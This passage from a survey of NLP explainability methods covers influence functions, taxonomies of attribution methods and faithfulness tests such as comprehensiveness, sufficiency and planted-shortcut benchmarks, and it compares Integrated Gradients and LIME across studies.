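Influence functions estimate how the error on one prediction would change if a particular text had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each text would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation, which Madsen and colleagues give as

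change in loss ≈ (1/n) · g(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(train)

Here n is the number of training texts, and the two g's are the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, one for the prediction and one for the training text. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those gradients change as the weights change. For example, if the model has one weight, the gradients are 2 and 3, H is 0.5 and n is 1,000, the result is 2 × 3 / 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.012. The positive result means removing the text would make the prediction slightly worse.

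TracIn, a related method, is simpler to compute because it does not use H. For each copy of the model saved during training, it takes the product of the two gradients and multiplies it by the learning rate at that point, then adds up the results. It works only if the developer kept those copies.

Han and colleagues tested influence functions on BERT by removing the 10% of training texts with the most influence and training the model again. The retrained model did significantly worse than when they removed the least influential texts or a random selection. But in their 2021 survey, Madsen and colleagues found little other validation on text. The most common test checks whether a method can find wrongly labelled examples, which measures an example's influence on itself rather than on other predictions.

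Explaining one prediction with influence functions also takes about as much computation as a full pass through the training data, although restricting the search to similar texts reduces this. For a large language model, access to the training data is usually a greater obstacle than the computation. An outsider would need both the weights and the training texts, which Casper and colleagues classify as two different kinds of access.

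Explanations from training data and from hidden states can complement each other, as they did when Anthropic's researchers investigated a Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian.

### Four other ways to sort the same method

Self-explanations and training data fit badly into El Zini and Awad's scheme, but other surveys have a place for them. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys of explainable AI and found that even the most detailed ones each covered aspects that the others lacked. Placing one method, Integrated Gradients, in several schemes shows what depends on the choice of criteria:

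| Sorted by | Place of Integrated Gradients | Methods in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| level, timing and model (El Zini and Awad's criteria) | output, post-hoc, model-specific | relevance propagation |
| scope and timing | local, with the timing unclear | LIME or attention |
| form of the explanation | input features | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, attention |
| mechanism | backpropagation | gradient times input |
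| transformer architecture | no place of its own | – |

By El Zini and Awad's criteria, Integrated Gradients explains a prediction, runs on a trained model and needs access to the model's internals. The criteria don't cover the form of the result, which is a score for each word, or its dependence on a baseline.

Danilevsky and colleagues sort explanations by whether they are local or global and whether they are self-explaining or post-hoc. They call a method self-explaining if it uses information that the model produces while making the prediction, and post-hoc if it needs an additional operation afterwards. They list gradient scores, which Integrated Gradients refines, as both self-explaining and post-hoc. "Post-hoc" seems the better label because the backward pass is an additional operation, though the confusion is understandable because the gradients come from the same network as the prediction.

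The self-explaining label covers 36 of their 50 papers, including many that use attention, so it groups attention heatmaps from ordinary networks with models designed to be readable. But it usefully separates the reasoning a chatbot gives before its answer, which is self-explaining, from an explanation the user requests later, which is post-hoc. Neither label implies that the text is faithful.

Madsen and colleagues sort methods by the form of explanation the reader receives. The forms include scores for input features, adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly to make the model err), influential training examples, counterfactual texts and explanations in natural language. Other categories cover explanations of a whole class or of the model in general. This scheme includes the two kinds of explanation that the three levels do not place, with self-explanations under natural language and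 explanations from training data under influential examples.

The scheme puts Integrated Gradients in the same row as LIME, SHAP, Anchors and attention, regardless of how much access to the model each needs. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods with similar explanations should compete on how well they reflect the model, and the rows show which methods those are. But explanations that look alike can mean different things. For the invented classifier, LIME gives "not" 0.54 and Integrated Gradients gives it 0.30, yet the reader sees a coloured word in both cases. Madsen and colleagues also warn that more abstract forms are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less well, which fairly describes self-explanations.

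*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) sorts explanation methods by mechanism. Siegel and colleagues list its five groups as similarity-based methods, analysis of internal structures, backpropagation, counterfactual intervention and self-explanatory models. The last group includes both models that generate explanations and architectures built to be explainable. Integrated Gradients belongs under backpropagation, and leave-one-out belongs under counterfactual intervention because it changes the input.

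Sorting by mechanism helps a user anticipate how a method might fail. Gradient-based methods can go wrong where the output levels off, and methods that delete words can produce texts that nobody would write. However, sorting this way separates methods used to answer the same question. For the invented classifier, leave-one-out gave the same scores as gradient times input, and Shapley values gave the same scores as Integrated Gradients, even though one method in each pair uses gradients and the other changes the input.

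*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by transformer architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT use context from both sides, decoder-only models such as GPT-4 write from left to right, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. Integrated Gradients could reasonably appear under all three architectures, because it needs only gradients and a baseline. The survey instead mentions it as a method for other kinds of model, and says that the size and generality of language models make such methods hard to apply to them directly. Larger models do require more computation, but the developers of Steerling-8B used the method on a language model with 8 billion parameters.

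Attribution methods in general appear under all three model types, and probes and attention-based methods under two. Self-explanations appear only under encoder-decoder models, because the two works Palikhe and colleagues list both used T5. Yet Randl and colleagues chose decoder-only models because they wanted models that could explain themselves. Some of the survey's categories therefore reflect which models researchers happened to use rather than which models a method can explain.

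Architecture does matter for some methods. One of the survey's examples, Progressive Inference by Kariyappa and colleagues, relies on a decoder-only model reading from left to right. The hidden state at each word depends only on the text so far, so a classifier can make a provisional prediction at every position in a single run. Each word's score is the change from the previous prediction to the one at that word. If the invented classifier worked this way, its predictions after "This is", "This is not" and "This is not bad" would be 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80, giving "not" a score of −0.10 and "bad" a score of 0.40.

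These are the changes that Shapley values record when "not" arrives first, but they are not averaged with the changes from the other order. "Bad" gets the credit for the joint effect only because it comes last in the sentence. Kariyappa and colleagues' second version combines many partly masked inputs with Kernel SHAP, which gives better scores but needs more runs. Neither version would work in this form on BERT, where the hidden state at "not" already depends on "bad".

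## Testing an explanation

For the sentence "This is not bad", Progressive Inference gives "bad" a score of 0.40 and "not" a score of −0.10, while the Shapley values are 0 for "bad" and 0.30 for "not". A reader can't tell from these scores alone which explanation better reflects the classifier.

People also accept bad explanations easily. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten reviews that a language model had labelled positive or negative. In half of the reviews, they highlighted the five words that mattered most according to the model's gradients. In the other half, they highlighted random words outside the top five. On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five gradient explanations but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people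 invent a connection when they see a prediction next to highlighted words.

Even experienced users can mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, prefers Integrated Gradients to SHAP for a sentiment classifier, partly because it highlights words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Those words make the explanations plausible, but the classifier could have relied on others. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, checked whether explanations that overlap with human markings also score better on a faithfulness test. In three language models, the correlation was below 0.04.

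### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A better test changes the text according to the explanation and measures how the prediction responds. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, define two scores for a set of highlighted words r:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here f(x) is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should lower that probability a lot, so a good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score. If they are enough for the prediction, keeping only those words should hardly lower the probability, so a good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name.

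For the invented classifier, "This" and "is" stay in every version, as before:

| Highlighted | Score without the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the highlighted words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| both | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |

The word "not" scores better than "bad" on both measures. Shapley values rank "not" first and Progressive Inference ranks "bad" first, so the test favours Shapley values.

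However, leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all rank "not" first, so all five get 0.70 and 0.40. They differ on whether "bad" contributed at all. Leave-one-out gives it 0.40, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give it 0. The two measures can't settle this because they use only how the words are ranked, not the size of their scores. Highlighting two words doesn't help either, since every method would then highlight both.

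The last row of the table shows another problem. The positive prediction depends on the two words together, so highlighting both is arguably the best explanation. It gets a perfect sufficiency score but the worst comprehensiveness score, because removing both words returns the classifier to a neutral 0.50, whereas removing only "not" leaves "This is bad", which it scores at 0.10.

The raw numbers also look better than they are. Someone who highlighted one of the two words at random would average 0.55 on comprehensiveness, so 0.70 is an improvement of only 0.15. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report scores for random rankings too. For longer texts, they average the results of highlighting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These are their results on three of the datasets, for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM:

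| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
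| e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME, a model-agnostic method, beat simple gradients, a model-specific one, on comprehensiveness in six of the seven datasets and on sufficiency in six. But the comparison probably favours LIME, because it calculates its scores by removing words and measuring how the prediction changes, as the test does.

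Whether attention or gradients ranks higher depends on the measure. Gradients scored better on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, while attention scored better on sufficiency in five, mostly by small margins. If a paper reported only one of these measures, either method could appear better.

### Tests with a known answer

When researchers measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they don't know which words the model actually used. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a film review in which four methods disagree about the word "eastwood". One gives it the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to react to actors' names couldn't tell from these scores whether it has.

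Their solution is to train a classifier whose reasons they know in advance:

1. They choose a shortcut, such as a made-up token that always goes with a positive label.
2. They copy some of the training texts, insert the shortcut and set the label to match it, whatever the text says. This makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. They train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. They test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
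5. They run each explanation method on the first model and count how many of the shortcut's tokens it ranks at the top.

Step 4 establishes that the model uses the shortcut. In the experiments, models trained on the enlarged datasets scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed, so a developer who checked only a standard test set wouldn't have noticed the shortcut.

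Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The last two resemble the shortcut a real sentiment classifier uses when it reacts to "3 out of 10" in a review, where "3" alone doesn't mean much. They are also the closest to "not bad", although the test checks only whether both tokens rank at the top, not whether their scores are right.

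They tested BERT and an LSTM on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that might be toxic. With three shortcuts each, that gives nine tests per model. Averaged over the nine, the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top was:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| length of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, best single setting for each model | 0.65 | 0.88 |
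| gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Other researchers had dismissed the method in the first row because its scores can't be negative. It was nearly perfect on BERT but the worst of the four on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that let information skip layers.

Small choices in running a method also mattered. On BERT, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.65 with a mask token as the baseline, 0.44 with zeros and 0.36 with the padding token. LIME averaged 0.68 with 100 altered copies of the input, about the same as the best version of Integrated Gradients, and 0.83 with 3,000. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision on BERT from near 1 to about 0.4. Someone who tests only one version of each method can therefore easily misjudge which method is best.

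This is the strongest kind of evidence in the section because the right answer is known, but it covers a narrow case. The shortcuts are artificial tokens, and Bastings and colleagues report a single training run for each model. A method that finds a planted token may still fail to explain a prediction that depends on the tone of a whole paragraph. The test also requires control over training, which LIME does not. A customer can run LIME on a commercial model but can't plant a shortcut in its training data, and so has to assume that results from other models carry over.

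### Integrated Gradients against LIME

Integrated Gradients (model-specific) and LIME (model-agnostic) are useful for comparing the two kinds of method because both are well known and give each word a score. On planted shortcuts in BERT, LIME matched or beat the best version of Integrated Gradients in all nine tests. On the LSTM, each was ahead in three tests and they tied in three.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, compared them on long film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News). They ranked nine methods on each of ten faithfulness measures and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better:

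| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| leave-one-out | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Integrated Gradients did better than LIME on IMDb but worse on AG News. The IMDb result is weak evidence about LIME in general, because Guo and colleagues ran it with only ten altered copies of each text. A film review has hundreds of words, and ten copies can't determine a score for each one. Bastings and colleagues used up to 300 times as many copies.

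Leave-one-out beat LIME on all four tasks in the table and Integrated Gradients on three, although it is the simplest method. It tied with DeepFaith on AG News. DeepFaith is Guo and colleagues' own method, a network that learns to produce explanations by training on the outputs of the other methods. Part of its training directly rewards agreement between its scores and the effects of removing words. Most of the ten measures test this same agreement, so DeepFaith's lead on IMDb is partly a result of that training.

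In the B-cos experiments, too, LIME beat a version of Integrated Gradients on news and film reviews but lost on hate speech. Neither method is consistently better across models, datasets or settings, and model-specific methods don't consistently beat model-agnostic ones. The best method for finding shortcuts in BERT uses gradients, but in three of Guo and colleagues' four tasks, the best or joint-best established method uses only queries.

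### Comparisons on large language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations from attention and from gradients on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept only the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections that preserved less of the prediction than its own selection did, so 50% is no better than chance.

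In 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, the explanation did worse than randomly chosen words. Most of these were gradient explanations. In one example, the gradient highlighted "a" and "movie" in a review that called a film gorgeous and seductive. On short film reviews, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models. This result agrees with DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency scores, which also measure how well the prediction holds when only the highlighted words remain, but not with their comprehensiveness scores.

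Basu and Chakraborty also repeated the test, but instead of deleting the other 80% of the words, they replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that would reveal a label. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the same attention explanations looked very good with deletion, with a win rate of 86.4%, but worse than random with replacement, at 42.6%. For Qwen on the same dataset, the win rates were 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement.

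In 5 of the 28 attention experiments, the choice between deleting and replacing words determined whether the win rate exceeded 55%, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. They recommend reporting results for both methods. This seems sensible because neither method produces normal text, and if the two results agree, the abnormal text is less likely to have caused them.

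Basu and Chakraborty argue that a high comprehensiveness score often reflects damage that any deletion would cause. To show this, they measured both comprehensiveness and win rate on the written reasoning of ten leading models. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film reviews but a win rate of only 20%. The two measures conflicted in 44% of 120 such comparisons, and comprehensiveness was the more favourable in nearly all of those. The comparison is a little unfair to DeYoung and colleagues, who published random scores next to their own and never proposed the cut-off of 0.5 that Basu and Chakraborty used. But the criticism does apply to the many later users who report only the raw score.

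Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different source of unfairness. Some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, to avoid a sharp cut between highlighted and other words. These tests keep more of the text for a method that gives every word a high attribution, which makes the method's explanations look more sufficient.

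Suppose one method gives "not" 0.90 and "bad" 0.70, and a second gives them 0.81 and 0.49. Both rank the words the same way. If we keep each word of the invented classifier's sentence with these probabilities, the average score falls from the original 0.80 to 0.63 with the first method and to 0.54 with the second. The first method looks more faithful only because its numbers are higher.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average. Raising the second method's scores to the power of 0.5 turns them into 0.90 and 0.70, which average 0.80, and the difference between the methods disappears. They repeat this for a range of averages to see whether a method is better at finding a few decisive words or at covering everything that mattered.

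They used the corrected test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to compare methods including attention, Integrated Gradients and Value Zeroing, which sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. Their method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on the corrected version of comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

These are the most careful recent tests on language models, but they mostly compare model-specific methods with one another. Basu and Chakraborty included no query-based method, and Value Zeroing, Huang and Chan's example of a method that alters the input, requires access to the model's internals. The tests therefore can't show whether someone who can only query a large model gets worse explanations than someone who has its weights.

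### What a fair comparison would need

A score also depends on the model being explained. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained several versions of LegalBERT to predict which human-rights articles a court case involves. In one version, they added a training penalty based on word pairs related to stereotypes. In another, they shuffled the pairs so that the penalty had no intended meaning. Both penalties worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations, while classification accuracy stayed about the same.

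The explanation method was identical throughout, so the change came from the models. If one team reports a sufficiency score for SHAP on its classifier and another reports one for Integrated Gradients on a different classifier, the difference may have nothing to do with the methods. A fair comparison has to use the same model, texts and number of highlighted words. It should also remove words in more than one way and include randomly selected words for comparison. Each method needs reasonable settings, because results from LIME with only ten altered copies, or from Integrated Gradients with a poor baseline, mostly reflect those settings.

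Explanation methods can be compared fairly only if they are meant to measure the same thing. For example, a test that removes one word at a time will favour leave-one-out, while one that checks whether the scores add up will favour Shapley values.

Comparing explanations across levels is even harder. The word intrusion test measures how readable an embedding dimension is, selectivity measures how far to trust a probe's accuracy, and comprehensiveness measures how much a prediction depends on certain words. A score of 75% on the first can't be meaningfully compared with 0.70 on the last. A perfectly readable dimension has no effect on comprehensiveness if the classifier ignores it.

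To compare explanations from different levels, researchers would have to test them on the same task. They could give one group of people LIME's scores for "This is not bad" and another group a description of the hidden state at "bad", then ask both to predict how the classifier will score "This is not good". A third group would make the same prediction without an explanation, to show how well people can guess. Mayne and colleagues' experiment on self-explanations uses a similar design, with language models in place of people.

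A 2021 survey by Madsen and colleagues describes three kinds of evaluation, following a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim. Functionally-grounded evaluation, such as measuring comprehensiveness, checks whether an explanation reflects the model. Human-grounded evaluation, such as the prediction exercise, checks whether it helps people with a simple task. Application-grounded evaluation checks whether it helps in the setting where people will use it, for example by measuring whether explanations help a team correct wrong labels. Madsen and colleagues say an application-grounded study should also include explanations written by people, to show whether the automatic ones add anything. Researchers rarely run these studies in language processing because they take a lot of time and the results apply to only one setting.

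### How people check explanations in practice

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common kind of method, used by 24 people (70.6%), but they mentioned 16 techniques. When asked why they had chosen a method, 52.9% of all respondents cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and only 29.4% rigorous research.

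Respondents could name several ways of checking their explanations:

| How they checked | Share |
|---|---|
| compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| ran a user study | 11.8% |
| did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |

The most common check is to compare an explanation with expert knowledge, which tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model. 44.1% of respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

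The 2026 survey's sample is small, and not all the respondents worked on text. But *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* also found that evaluation was a major difficulty. It is based on interviews with 15 people in the field, 73% of whom had low satisfaction with current methods. The survey's respondents were happier, with 76.5% calling explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more likely to take part. These ratings are also hard to interpret because nearly a quarter of respondents had not checked whether their explanations were faithful.

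Moshkovitz and colleagues blame a shortage of definitions and tests, not of methods. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. They checked only 25 cases, and the model's answers agreed with their own in 88% of them.

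They recommend that researchers put these foundations ahead of further ad hoc methods. Under their checklist, a paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal. It should also identify a concrete use and evaluate the explanations with the people who would use them. They don't call for a pause on new methods, and they exempt research that studies model internals mainly for scientific understanding.

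Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the field is too immature for foundations, because many current methods are broken and it would be better to abandon them than to build theories around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations that future methods would also have to meet, not necessarily theorems about existing methods.

Another objection is that new methods produce useful results quickly, while foundational work may take years. Advocates of foundational work respond that this view is short-sighted, since good principles could save researchers from many dead ends. This is their weakest reply, because it depends on a future benefit that nobody can measure yet. A developer who needs to debug a classifier this month has good reason to use whatever method is available.

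The last objection is that theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning, where engineers found architectures that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in its improving predictions, and that research on explanations has none. The changing ranking of Integrated Gradients and LIME supports their reply. But planted shortcuts do provide a clear signal for finding the words that a classifier wrongly relies on, and researchers can improve methods for that narrow purpose without first agreeing on what an explanation is.
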